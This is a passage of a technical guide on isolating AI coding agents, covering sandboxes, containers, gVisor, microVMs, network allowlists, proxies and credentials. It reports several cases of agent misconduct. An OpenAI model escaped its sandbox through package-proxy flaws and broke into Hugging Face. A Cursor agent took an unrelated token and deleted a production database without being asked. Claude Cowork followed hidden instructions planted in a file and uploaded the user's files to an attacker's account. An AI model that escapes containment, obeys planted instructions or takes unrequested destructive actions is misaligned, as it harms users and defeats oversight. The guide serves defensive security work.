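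Much of the loss in success rate may come from removing the agent's administrator rights. For one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the rate fell from 71.9% to 56.6% when the agent lost only those rights, and to 53.9% under the full policy. A devbox can avoid some of this loss by giving the agent full rights over a machine that is isolated from everything else.

### Expected loss

A simple model shows how the two kinds of control fit together. For each resource *r* that the agent can reach, let *p(r)* be the chance that the agent harms it during a task, and *c(r)* the cost of that harm. Then:

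**expected loss = Σ *p(r)* × *c(r)*, summed over every reachable resource *r***

Policy lowers *p(r)*. Structure removes *r* from the sum. With some invented numbers for the online shop, the calculation looks like this:

| Resource | Chance of harm per task | Cost of harm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code and test database | 1% | $5,000 | $50 |
| Live database | 0.1% | $2,000,000 | $2,000 |
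| Exported customer records | 0.05% | $1,000,000 | $500 |

The total is $2,550 per task. A classifier that stops 83% of each kind of harmful action reduces it to about $430. A devbox without the live database or the customer records reduces it to $50, even if the agent behaves no better. Using both reduces it to $8.50.

This overstates the benefit of structural limits, because boundaries fail too. A virtual machine can have a bug, and an engineer can misconfigure a network rule or copy the wrong key onto a devbox. Suppose this exposes the live database and the customer records in one task out of every thousand. If the agent is as likely to harm them as before, they add $2.50 to the devbox's $50. But if the agent looks for openings and exploits every one it finds, they add $3,000. That is a thousandth of what the same agent would cost with open access, but more than the original total. The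 boundary's reliability therefore matters most when the agent is hostile or follows an attacker's instructions.

The advantage of structural limits is that they need not fail when the model's judgement does. Cleverly worded text might mislead both an agent and the classifier that checks it, but it won't change a network rule. A structural failure can still affect many tasks at once, for example if a company copies a misconfigured machine image to every devbox.

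The model also treats each resource separately, although an agent can combine them. For example, removing a forgotten settings file that contains the database password also lowers *p(r)* for the database.

### What policy controls can add

Structural limits can't remove an agent's access to the resources it needs for its work. An agent asked to delete old branches, for example, must have permission to delete branches. The operating system and the code host can check that permission, but they can't determine which branches the user meant.

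In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of error using 69 operations tasks, such as deleting a stale branch or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of each task's instruction. Some named the exact target, while others used a phrase like "the old one" that could refer to several things. In 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted, depending on the agent and model, it changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary. Many of the instructions were deliberately vague, so errors are probably less common in everyday use. But the agents mostly guessed when they could have asked, and warnings that a mistake would affect shared or production systems barely made them less likely to act.

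A classifier or a person can compare an action with the user's request. Anthropic gives an example from its own staff in which a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked this because the role didn't match the request. A permission system would have let it through if the user was allowed to assign that role.

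*Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) explains why ordinary access control can't judge prompts and other natural language. An operating system applies formal rules, and the program it is checking can't influence the decision. No formal language exists yet for writing such rules about natural language, so developers use models, which can give different answers to the same question.

Sometimes neither the request nor the command reveals the danger. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a test in which the user asked an agent to deploy a project by running a program called `tool`. Auto mode allowed the command, but the program also replaced one of the project's source files with a comment. A sandbox around the project wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent needed write access to the project's files.

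The system in *Shall We Approve?* first runs the command in a sandbox and gives an automated approver a short report of what changed, so the approver can judge the command by its effects before they become permanent. The report showed the overwritten file, so the approver blocked the command, and the agent completed the deployment by copying the files itself. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report.

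## Processes, containers and virtual machines as boundaries

A sandbox stops a forbidden action only if some component blocks it. Suppose the online shop's agent runs a test script from a public code library, and an attacker has added a line that writes a command into `~/.bashrc`, the programmer's shell startup file. The command would run whenever she opened a terminal. On a laptop without a sandbox, the write succeeds because the script runs with her user ID.

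Developers commonly use four kinds of boundary to isolate coding agents: process sandboxes, containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines. Each handles the same write by an agent differently, and a bug in each would expose different parts of the developer's laptop.

### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox runs the command on the developer's computer and adds another check to the kernel's usual ones. The harness sets the limits just before it starts the command, and every program the command starts inherits them.

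On a Mac, harnesses use Seatbelt, which is part of macOS. The harness gives the kernel a profile, a set of rules about files and connections. When the script tries to open `~/.bashrc` for writing, its user ID passes the ordinary permission check, but the kernel returns an error because the profile allows writing only in the project folder.

Linux has several mechanisms, which harnesses often combine:

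- Landlock lets a program give up its own access to files. The program names the folders it still needs, and the kernel refuses to open files for writing anywhere else.
- Bubblewrap builds a private view of the filesystem for a command. Some folders can be read-only in this view and others can be missing. If the home folder is read-only, the kernel refuses the write to `~/.bashrc`.
- Seccomp filters system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. It can block whole kinds of request, such as opening a network connection, but it can't see which file a program wants to open. It therefore can't protect `~/.bashrc` without also blocking writes to the project.

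In November 2025, Codex on Linux used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict network access, according to an analysis published by Willison (2025). *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex also used bubblewrap by May 2026.

A sandboxed command still shares the host's kernel and can use any file the rules leave open. Gaining root (administrator) access doesn't normally let it escape the sandbox, because Landlock and Seatbelt restrict root's processes too. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), an article about an open-source tool that uses both, notes that the limits last for the life of the process. Linux sandboxes also usually disable the mechanism that `sudo` needs to gain extra rights. But these protections depend on the kernel, so an attacker who exploits a bug to take control of the kernel can remove them.

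Process sandboxes start quickly because no new system has to boot. *Sandlock* (2026) presents a Linux sandbox designed to start in under 10 milliseconds. Compatibility is a bigger problem. Anthropic warns in *Sandboxing*, its documentation for Claude Code's local sandbox, that `docker` and the file-watching program `watchman` don't work inside it. Recent versions of Ubuntu also need an extra security setting before bubblewrap will run.

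Docker's *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* (2025) argues that such sandboxes isolate the agent's process but not the environment it needs, so routine work like installing packages leads to constant permission prompts. Docker sells an alternative, but the objection has some merit, because a command can't download a library if the sandbox blocks the network.

### Containers

A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, other processes and the network. The kernel creates this view with a feature called namespaces, which bubblewrap also uses. A container usually starts from an image, a package of the programs and libraries that a project needs.

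Inside a container, the attacker's write to `~/.bashrc` succeeds, but it changes a file in the container's own home folder, which disappears with the container. No path inside the container leads to the programmer's real startup file. The host's kernel needs to refuse writes only to folders she has shared with the container as read-only. She normally shares the project folder with write access so that the agent's edits reach her.

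The container shares the host's kernel as well as those folders. By default, root in a Docker container is the host's root user with many of its powers removed. An agent that becomes root is still limited to the separate views and still lacks those powers, unless somebody started the container with full privileges or gave it control of the host's Docker service.

A kernel bug can break the boundary even if the configuration is sound. Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* suggests that containers alone aren't enough, citing recent Linux vulnerabilities that let an ordinary user become root.

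Containers run most Linux tools without changes and let an agent install packages without changing the laptop, but they were designed for finished software. In TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes*, Docker's president, Mark Cavage, says that agents "break the container model" because developers expect to leave a container unchanged while it runs, and an agent immediately tries to install packages and start databases. Docker's agent product, Docker Sandboxes, began in November 2025 with containers inside a virtual machine. By March 2026 it ran agents in microVMs, partly so that the agents could use Docker more safely.

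### A kernel that runs as a program

A user-space kernel is an ordinary program that does a kernel's work for the processes in a sandbox. The best-known example is Google's gVisor. When the script tries to open `~/.bashrc` for writing, the request goes to gVisor instead of the host's kernel. As in a container, the path normally leads to a private file, and gVisor allows the write. If the folder is read-only, gVisor blocks the write.

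gVisor still needs the host's kernel for memory, storage and network traffic, but it makes only a limited range of requests. Vaughan (2026) reports that its filter allows 84 system calls, while Linux has more than 300. An attacker would usually have to find a bug in gVisor and then another in the part of the host's kernel that those 84 calls can reach. Root inside the sandbox exists only in gVisor's own records and brings no extra rights on the host.

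The disadvantage is that gVisor has to imitate Linux closely. *Sandlock* mentions slower performance and compatibility problems with build tools that depend on fine details of system calls. Pillar Security, a security vendor, adds that the boundary now depends on gVisor's own correctness. Even so, the cloud company Modal runs more than 20,000 containers in gVisor, according to Pillar Security, and Anthropic uses it on its servers for the code that Claude runs in claude.ai conversations.

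### Virtual machines and microVMs

A virtual machine has its own kernel, the guest kernel. A hypervisor on the host uses processor features to isolate the guest's memory. A microVM is a virtual machine with most of the simulated hardware removed so it starts faster. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for Macs, notes that Amazon uses its Firecracker microVMs for the cloud services Lambda and Fargate, and that the agent-sandbox providers E2B and Vercel use them too.

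In a virtual machine, the guest kernel handles the write to `~/.bashrc` and puts the attacker's line on the guest's virtual disk, which doesn't contain the programmer's real file. If she has shared a folder with the guest, the guest passes file requests for it to a program on the host, which can reject writes.

An agent with root access can change the guest kernel's own rules, so it matters that the refusal comes from the host. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms in the virtual machine for Claude Cowork. Two work outside the guest kernel and would still work if the agent became root. Anthropic kept the other four minimal because the outer two provide most of the protection.

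A developer can therefore let the agent run as root inside the machine. MicroVMs can be inconvenient, though. Fedora Magazine warns that with the software it chose, the default memory is too small for coding agents, the machine always starts as root even if the developer specifies another user, and an older version didn't register the Enter key.

Escapes from virtual machines are still possible because hypervisors have bugs and guests on the same computer share a processor. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) cites a 2023 paper, *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms*, which found a processor weakness that let data leak between Firecracker microVMs but caused no such leak on the same kind of hardware without virtualisation.

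### Cost and strength

| | Process sandbox | Container | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of the write to `~/.bashrc` | The host's kernel refuses it | It changes a private file | It changes a private file | It changes a file on the guest's disk |
| What refuses a write to a read-only folder | Host's kernel | Host's kernel | gVisor | Guest kernel, or a program on the host for a shared folder |
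| Shared with the host | Kernel and all files the rules leave open | Kernel and chosen folders | Chosen folders and a small part of the kernel | Chosen folders, hypervisor and processor |
| If the agent becomes root inside | Limits stay on the process | Most limits stay, depending on configuration | Root has no extra rights on the host | Only limits outside the guest are dependable |
| Start-up | Below 10 ms (*Sandlock*'s goal) | About 90 ms (Daytona) | No guest to boot, but slower system calls | About 150 ms (E2B) |
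| Typical compatibility problem | Tools that need other folders or Docker | Running Docker inside | Build tools that depend on exact Linux behaviour | Memory settings and host tools |

Pillar Security's figures for Daytona and E2B, two companies that sell sandboxes, describe different products, so the comparison is only rough. Fedora Magazine gives "hundreds of milliseconds" for microVMs in general.

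A difference of 60 milliseconds hardly matters for a task that lasts several minutes, but it matters more if the harness creates a new sandbox for every command. *Sandlock* gives the example of a Python program that runs for 50 milliseconds. At E2B's figure, starting the microVM would take three times as long as running the program.

The security ranking is less certain than the table may suggest. *SideKernel* treats containers as weaker than microVMs but leaves open how Seatbelt compares with them, because that depends on which attacks one expects. A strict Seatbelt profile that hides the home folder might protect a developer's files better than a microVM with access to the whole folder.

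*AI Code Sandboxes* compares five sandbox engines by how much code an attacker can reach, how much each engine reveals about the host, its past vulnerabilities, how quickly its developers fix bugs, and how thoroughly automated tests search for new ones. Vaughan reports on his blog, apparently from this study, that E2B and Microsandbox revealed none of the host details on the study's list, gVisor revealed two, and Daytona's containers revealed ten, including the kernel version. Such details can help an attacker choose a suitable bug, though they don't break a boundary by themselves.

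### The default rules in Codex and Claude Code

The kind of boundary matters less if its rules are loose. By default, Codex uses a process sandbox on the developer's own computer. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the built-in `:workspace` profile, where the workspace is usually the project's Git repository:

- Commands can write inside the workspace.
- The folders `.git` and `.codex` inside it are read-only.
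- Commands can read most files that the user can read, anywhere on the computer.
- Commands have no network access.

The two read-only folders contain settings that could later cause code to run outside the sandbox or loosen Codex's limits. Other files in the workspace can do the same, so the protection is incomplete.

OpenAI lets commands read many files outside the repository because ordinary tasks would often break if compilers and other build tools couldn't reach the libraries and settings they need. The company admits that commands may therefore be able to read sensitive files, such as settings that contain API keys.

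The shop programmer's agent could read her cloud key, her SSH key and the exported customer records, but the network rule kept its commands from using the keys remotely or uploading the records. If she turned on unrestricted network access to install a library, the agent's commands could do both. Even with the network off, a key that the agent prints goes to the model's provider, because the harness runs outside the sandbox and adds the output of each command to the prompt.

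NVIDIA ranks these protections similarly. It says sandboxes must block writes outside the workspace and to all configuration files, but only recommends that they block reads outside the workspace and have their own kernel.

OpenAI chose not to use a virtual machine or container because many developers have set up their laptops in ways that are hard to reproduce elsewhere. InfoQ (2026) reports the same reasoning on Windows, where OpenAI rejected a disposable virtual machine because Codex needs the developer's own tools and repositories. The company instead created an identity called `sandbox-write`. When a command tries to write, Windows checks both the user's normal permissions and whether the folder grants access to this identity. The startup file's folder does not grant that access, so the command cannot change the file.

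OpenAI also considered Windows integrity labels, which mark some processes as less trusted. To use them, it would have had to open the workspace to every low-trust process on the computer, not only Codex.

Claude Code's local sandbox, which uses Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux, has file rules similar to Codex's. By default, commands can write only in the working folder but can read almost everywhere. The sandbox differs from Codex's in how it starts and how it handles network access. According to Anthropic's documentation from May 2026, the user has to turn the sandbox on, and if it can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it unless a setting forbids this. Sandboxed commands can reach approved websites through a proxy, and Claude Code asks the user about new ones.

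The sandbox also covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules. A programmer who blocks commands from reading her home folder therefore has to check that her permission rules block the built-in tools too. She can make an exception for the project folder, but some commands may still fail because their settings are elsewhere in the home folder.

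### Where the agent loop runs

The harness can run inside or outside the boundary. Codex and Claude Code normally keep it outside and sandbox only the commands.

The first version of Claude Cowork ran the whole agent loop inside its virtual machine. The agent could see the user's chosen folder and the `.claude` settings folder, but nothing else on the desktop. Any failure while the machine was starting made Cowork unusable, so Anthropic moved the loop to the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine. If the virtual machine fails now, Claude can still answer the user and help find the fault.

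Anthropic says moving the harness out of the virtual machine had little effect on security because the virtual machine still limits the code that the agent runs. That seems right for the code itself, but the harness now processes the model's replies and command results on the user's desktop, so a bug in the harness could expose the desktop directly. In the old design, an attacker would also have had to escape from the virtual machine.

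Anthropic separately moved local MCP servers, which are add-on programs that connect an agent to other software, from the virtual machine to the host. It did this because the servers were hard to audit inside the virtual machine, broke when the machine's software changed, and sometimes needed local programs such as databases. The virtual machine no longer limits what an agent does through these servers, so administrators have to decide which ones to allow.

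Moving the loop outside can also protect credentials. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents keeps credentials away from code that the model writes by separating the harness from the place where commands run, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026). If a container fails, the toolkit can restore the agent's work from the last checkpoint in a new one.

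*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes three prototypes in which existing coding agents (Claude Code, Codex or the open-source Pi) send every command to a separate Linux sandbox. The sandbox can access only the folders and network hosts the user allows. One prototype uses WebAssembly (a format for running code inside another program) as the boundary, another uses Apple's containers, and the third uses a conventional virtual machine. Since all three use the same protocols, a developer can change the boundary without changing the agent.

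### Exceptions from outside the boundary

A harness outside the boundary may be able to make exceptions to it, as Claude Code's can. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude analyzes the failure and may retry the command with a request to run it unsandboxed. If the user approves the resulting permission prompt, the command runs with the user's full rights. An administrator can remove this option by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false`, but commands on an exclusion list still run outside the sandbox.

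Moving the loop to the host doesn't require giving it this power. In Cowork's current design, the harness runs outside the virtual machine, but the agent's code is still subject to the machine's limits. For its own staff, OpenAI requires Codex to use a read-only or workspace sandbox, and an automatic reviewer handles requests for some further actions.

Fixed rules can make exceptions more predictable. Amazon's cloud division released Strands Box in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes how the tool runs an agent inside Seatbelt and sends the agent's commands and network traffic through a policy engine. For example, a rule can block outgoing web requests once the agent has read a file of customer data. The engine does not check access to files that the user shares directly, so only Seatbelt restricts it. Amazon's Marc Brooker concedes that the extra software creates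 more opportunities for bugs, and that a bug could let an agent bypass the policy.

### Comparisons of existing tools

Studies of source code show which protections developers have built, but not how well those protections resist attack. Barbaste and colleagues examined the July 2026 versions of eleven harnesses, about four million lines of code. Eight were also in the study's April edition, so the researchers could compare their code three months apart. For Claude Code, they used a circulating source snapshot, which may not match the released product exactly. They compared seven parts of each harness, including safety controls, and chose not to rank the systems.

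Coding agents vary widely in their built-in safeguards. Mini-SWE-Agent, a 100-line research program, limits only cost and the number of steps. Codex combines policy rules, a model that reviews approval requests, and sandboxes for three operating systems. Mini-SWE-Agent can still be safe if it runs inside a separate boundary such as a devbox.

In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) reached a somewhat different conclusion after studying 13 open-source agents chosen from 22 candidates: their approaches to isolating commands had converged, but their ways of managing memory and choosing models had not. The sample contains many research agents and leaves out Claude Code, so it is weaker evidence about commercial products.

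*Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), written for the security company Kudelski Security, compares four tools: nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. Nono relies on Landlock and Seatbelt, while Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox use virtual machines. According to NVIDIA's promotional page for OpenShell, *What is the best tool for sandboxing an AI coding agent* (2026), that tool combines Landlock and seccomp and sets them up through Docker. The developer's choice among the four therefore determines how much of her laptop's kernel the agent can reach.

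TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reports a September 2026 test of four sandboxes: Claude Code's, nono and two that TNG had developed. The company built a fake app with a file full of API keys and tried six kinds of attack against them. None of the sandboxes blocked every attack, but all four did better than no sandbox. Six kinds of attack are too few for a reliable ranking, and TNG had an interest in its own tools doing well.

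### A production key inside the boundary

Suppose the shop programmer moves her agent into a Firecracker microVM and copies in her cloud key so that the agent can read some logs. The script from the public library can no longer reach her real `~/.bashrc`. But if the network rules allow connections to Amazon, the script can use the key to delete the live database. The guest kernel and hypervisor handle the request as ordinary network traffic, and no file on the laptop changes.

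Help Net Security makes the same point about nono's competitors: an agent with too many permissions still has every key it was given, even inside a container or microVM. A stronger hypervisor wouldn't help the shop. The programmer would have to keep the key out of the machine, use one that can only read logs, or block the route to the service that deletes databases.

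## Network access and approved destinations

Controlling where the shop's agent can connect means deciding separately whether it can reach production over the company's internal network and whether it can send data to the internet.

A sandbox can block private networks while leaving the public internet open, or do the reverse. According to *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation*, a blog post by the vendor Aident, the agent sandbox in Google's Kubernetes service blocks private networks by default but allows connections to the public internet. An agent there couldn't contact an internal database server, but it could send the company's source code to an outside server. A company can also create the reverse problem by accident if it blocks its agents' internet access but leaves them on the same private network as the live database.

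### Separating the agent from production

Cloud providers let customers create private networks, in which machines have addresses that work only inside the network. A route table determines where traffic for each range of addresses goes. If no route leads from the devbox to the production network, the agent can't connect to the live database server even if it has the right password.

The shop would need to separate several things:

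- **Cloud accounts.** Development and production each get their own account with its own users and permissions. A key from the development account has no power over production unless somebody in the production account grants it.
- **Private networks.** Each account has its own network, and two such networks don't exchange traffic by default.
- **Links between networks.** Peering joins two private networks directly, once both owners agree and add routes. Company VPNs and central network hubs can join them too. The shop must leave all of these links out.

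An agent in a separate account can still log in to the production database if a peering link joins the two accounts' networks and the agent finds the database password. If a production key is on the devbox, the agent can use it through Amazon's public service even when the networks are separate.

Shared services can weaken the separation between development and production. Suppose the two networks each have a peering link to a third network, which holds a package server and a log server. Amazon's cloud doesn't forward traffic from one peering link to another, so a devbox can't send traffic through the third network to production. But if one of the shared servers accepts requests from the devbox and makes its own connections to production, the agent may be able to reach production through that server.

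Developers' laptops often reach production through the company's VPN. The prototype that Winninger describes uses a firewall on the host to drop everything the agent sends to private addresses or to the developer's VPN, whether the agent runs in a container or a virtual machine. The only internal address the agent can reach is a proxy, which needs a narrow exception because its address falls inside a blocked range. A complete set of rules also covers the host itself, where developers often run databases and other services that the sandbox doesn't need.

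### How a request leaves the sandbox

An egress proxy is a program outside the sandbox that makes approved connections for the programs inside. For example, if the agent runs `pip install` to download a library from `pypi.org`, the public registry of Python packages, the proxy connects to `pypi.org` only if it is an approved destination.

1. The sandbox has no direct route to the internet. Its settings tell `pip` where to find the proxy, but they don't provide the security. If a program ignores them and tries to connect directly, the firewall drops its traffic.
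2. `pip` asks the proxy for a connection to `pypi.org`.
3. The proxy looks for that name on its allowlist.
4. If the name is there, the proxy finds the site's numerical address, opens the connection and passes data in both directions. Otherwise it refuses, and `pip` reports an error.

Products handle blocked network requests differently. Claude Code's local sandbox can ask the user whether to allow a new domain. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which works on repositories remotely, adds a warning to the pull request that names the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. A reviewer can then judge whether the approved list is missing a legitimate destination or the agent did something strange.

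The proxy looks up addresses itself because a lookup also sends text to servers outside the sandbox. NVIDIA recommends that sandboxes use only designated, trusted servers for lookups. A stricter design gives the sandbox no lookup service.

At step 3, the proxy can usually read only the name of the site. `pip` encrypts the rest of the request, so the proxy can't distinguish a download from an upload. To enforce rules about individual pages or functions, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again, and the sandbox has to trust the proxy's certificate. This also exposes every password and file in the decrypted traffic to the proxy. NVIDIA's OpenShell can decrypt traffic this way. Winninger chose not to, so that the proxy never handles the contents.

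### Why file limits and network limits need each other

When Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox in 2025, it argued that limits on file access and network access don't work without each other. If the agent can read an SSH key and connect anywhere, it can send the key to an attacker. If it has no network access but can write anywhere, it can add a command to the programmer's shell startup file, and that command will later run with her normal network access.

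An agent that can change its sandbox's settings might be able to add a domain to its own allowlist. GitLab, a company that hosts code and runs CI, offers agents that work inside its CI jobs. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes a sandbox that stops these agents from writing to the folder that holds its settings.

GitLab also blocks most Unix sockets by default. Programs on the same machine use these sockets to communicate, and each socket appears as a file. Some connect to powerful services, such as the one that controls Docker, so access to a single file can let an agent use the service behind it.

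If GitLab's sandbox can't start, the agent runs without any of these limits unless an administrator has blocked this. GitLab therefore suggests a second firewall on the machine that runs the job, so that the agent still has some network limits without the sandbox.

### No access, an allowlist or full access

Package installation is where developers notice network limits most, since many projects depend on hundreds of public libraries.

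| Network setting | Installing a package during a task | Where data can go |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Fails, unless the package is already on the machine | Only through channels that the setting doesn't cover |
| Allowlist | Works if the registry is on the list | To any service on the list |
| Full access | Works from any source | Anywhere on the internet |

A "no access" setting rarely blocks all outbound traffic. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, requests to GitHub, to add-on tools and to Anthropic itself travel by separate paths, so they still work when the user sets network access to "None". Requests also still work to sites for which the user has stored an API key with Anthropic's credential broker, which adds keys to requests outside the sandbox.

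The vendors also choose different defaults. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that Codex's cloud version blocks internet access while the agent works, unless the user changes the setting. GitHub and Anthropic start with preset allowlists that include common package registries. GitLab allows little beyond its own services. It offers a similar preset but leaves it off by default and warns that somebody could use the preset's domains to take data out.

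Anthropic's preset list of approved destinations has more than 100 entries. One covers every subdomain of `amazonaws.com`, where Amazon's cloud services receive most of their commands. By default, then, a production AWS key left in the session would work even if the internal networks were carefully separated.

OpenAI (2026) lets its own employees' Codex agents reach expected destinations freely, requires approval for unfamiliar ones and blocks some sites, such as `pastebin.com`, where anyone can post text. Codex's web searches use OpenAI's stored copies of pages instead of contacting the live sites.

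### Package mirrors and early downloads

A company can let agents install packages without giving them access to public registries by running a package mirror, an internal server that holds copies of packages. The agent's package manager downloads from the mirror, and the firewall blocks the public registry. If the mirror contains only versions that the company has approved, it also protects the agent from newly published malicious packages.

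Many package mirrors work as caches. When someone first requests a package, the mirror downloads it from the public registry and keeps a copy. This means the company doesn't have to choose packages in advance, but it gives little protection against malicious ones. The mirror also needs its own internet connection.

Another way is to download everything before the agent starts. In the cloud version of OpenAI's Codex, a setup script installs the project's dependencies with full internet access. The agent then starts, by default without internet access. Anthropic also runs a setup script first and, if it finishes within about five minutes, saves the resulting disk as a snapshot. Later sessions start from the snapshot, which Anthropic rebuilds after about a week or when the user changes the script or the allowed sites. Unlike Codex's script, Anthropic's is subject to the session's network setting,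 so installations fail if it's set to "None".

Early downloading works best when the project's dependencies are known. If the agent needs another library partway through a task, it can't download it, and a developer has to change the setup script. Setup is also risky because packages can run code during installation, and a malicious one could contact its author while the network is still open. GitHub's firewall wouldn't prevent this because it doesn't cover setup steps. If Anthropic's snapshot preserved a malicious package, later sessions would start with it already installed.

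### Anthropic's defect in Claude Cowork

Restricting an agent to an allowlist of domains is not enough to secure its network access, as a security report about Claude Cowork from outside Anthropic showed.

Cowork needs Anthropic's API, so its allowlist included `api.anthropic.com`. Many other customers use the same address, and the API lets customers upload files to their accounts. In the reported attack, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The proxy checked that the destination was on the allowlist, but not whose account would receive the files.

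The virtual machine and the allowlist both worked as designed. Anthropic concluded that an allowlist is better understood as a "capability grant", because approving a domain also approves every function available at that domain.

The company fixed the flaw with a new proxy that inspects traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token Anthropic issued for the current session, so a request with an attacker's key fails. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf.

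Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. But an agent with root access to the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy.

Anthropic's engineers also note that the established parts of their systems, such as the hypervisor and gVisor, have held up, while the part that failed was an allowlist proxy they had written themselves. A company that builds its own proxy to get finer rules should expect to devote much of its security testing to that proxy.

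### Borrowing another service's connection

An agent may also reach destinations that aren't on the approved list. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox during an internal test of its cybersecurity abilities and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The sandbox had no internet access, but it could contact a package proxy that did. According to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026), the model found previously unknown flaws in the proxy and was on the open internet within about an hour.

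GitLab concludes that an allowlist gives an agent the same network access as "any destination it can take over". This also applies to internal networks, where an agent that takes over the shop's package mirror can connect to production if the mirror can.

OpenHands' *Agent Sandboxing*, a vendor's response to the incident, recommends an internal package registry and a firewall that blocks other traffic. This is sensible, but it wouldn't have been enough by itself, since the model escaped through much the same kind of service. GitLab recommends these further steps:

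- Block the functions of the package server that an ordinary download never uses, such as its administration pages.
- Let the package server connect only to the registries it copies from.
- Watch for unusual traffic, such as large transfers out of the network or many requests for packages that don't exist.
- Protect any internal service that an untrusted program can reach as if it were exposed to the internet.

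Limiting the package server's own connections probably helps most, because it still works if the agent takes control of the server. The other measures depend on preventing the attack or noticing it in time.

The model in this case had strong hacking skills and was stuck on a security test, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an agent would attack a package server during an ordinary coding task. But GitLab points out that CI machines and hosted sandboxes have the same structure, and many companies designed their allowlists solely to stop data from leaving.

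### Narrowing a three-item allowlist

Docker's documentation gives an example allowlist for an agent that needs a model provider, package registries and a code host. All other destinations are blocked. Suppose the shop uses a similar list for the discount-code repair.

| Destination | Intended use | What else it permits | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code host | Fetch the shop's code and deliver a branch | Copying the code to a stranger's repository | Allow only the shop's repository |
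| Code host | | Changing the shop's main branch | Protect that branch on the code host |
| Package registry | Download libraries | Publishing a package that contains the shop's code | Allow only download requests |
| Package registry | | Installing a package that nobody has checked | Use a mirror of approved packages |
| Model provider | Send prompts and receive replies | Uploading files to another customer's account | Accept only the session's own token |
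| Model provider | | Using functions the agent doesn't need, such as file storage | Allow only the function that answers prompts |

Most of these rules require a proxy that can inspect more than the site's name. GitHub's firewall accepts either a domain, which also covers its subdomains, or a web address with a path, which covers only that path and anything below it. A path rule could limit the agent to one project on a package server that hosts many.

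OpenAI offers a rule that allows GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally only retrieve information, and blocks types such as POST and DELETE, which can send or change data. This suits a package registry, but it wouldn't suit the code host or a model API, because Git uses POST even to fetch code over the web and programs use it to send prompts to a model. The rule makes it harder to take data out, but not impossible, because even a GET request sends a little text to the server.

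A proxy that understands the code host's API can control access more precisely by filtering individual requests. Anthropic's GitHub proxy refuses API requests about any repository that the user hasn't attached to the session. It also refuses all requests to GitHub's GraphQL API, probably because they all go to the same address, so the path doesn't show what a request will do. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, notes that a custom proxy can enforce permissions even if the service behind it doesn't offer them.

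The shop should still check what such a proxy covers. Anthropic described a branch check in 2025, but it no longer appears in the company's documentation. According to the current version, the proxy doesn't limit which branches a push can update, and users should set up branch protection on GitHub. Without branch protection, the agent repairing the discount code could change the main branch directly, and automatic deployment might then install the change in production.

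Narrower rules also can't block the transfers the agent needs to do its work. It has to send the code it reads to the model provider and push its work to a branch. If the repository is public, anything the agent writes to that branch becomes public too, even if every rule in the table works.

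## Credentials and what they authorise

Network rules determine which services an agent can contact, but the credential sent with a request mostly controls what the service does for the agent.

Many credentials are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. When a request arrives, the service looks up the token's account and permissions, and carries out the operation if the permissions cover it. The service usually can't tell whether a person or an agent sent the request, or whether it came from a laptop, a devbox or a stranger's server. Some services let a customer set up further checks, such as accepting a key only from certain network addresses.

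An experiment by Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University shows how little it matters who sends a key. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that they published 300 container images containing decoy keys. Over four months, more than 5,000 internet addresses sent over 140,000 requests with the AWS keys. In the first round of 100 images, the median time before somebody used a key was 51 seconds. Some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys in the second round had restricted permissions, and nobody used those to run a model. Providers enforce such restrictions on their own servers, so they still apply after a thief copies the key.

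### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that database.

The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the deletion happened like this:

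1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment and ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.
4. It used `curl`, a common program for making web requests, to send Railway's API the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID.
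5. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. The volume held the production database.

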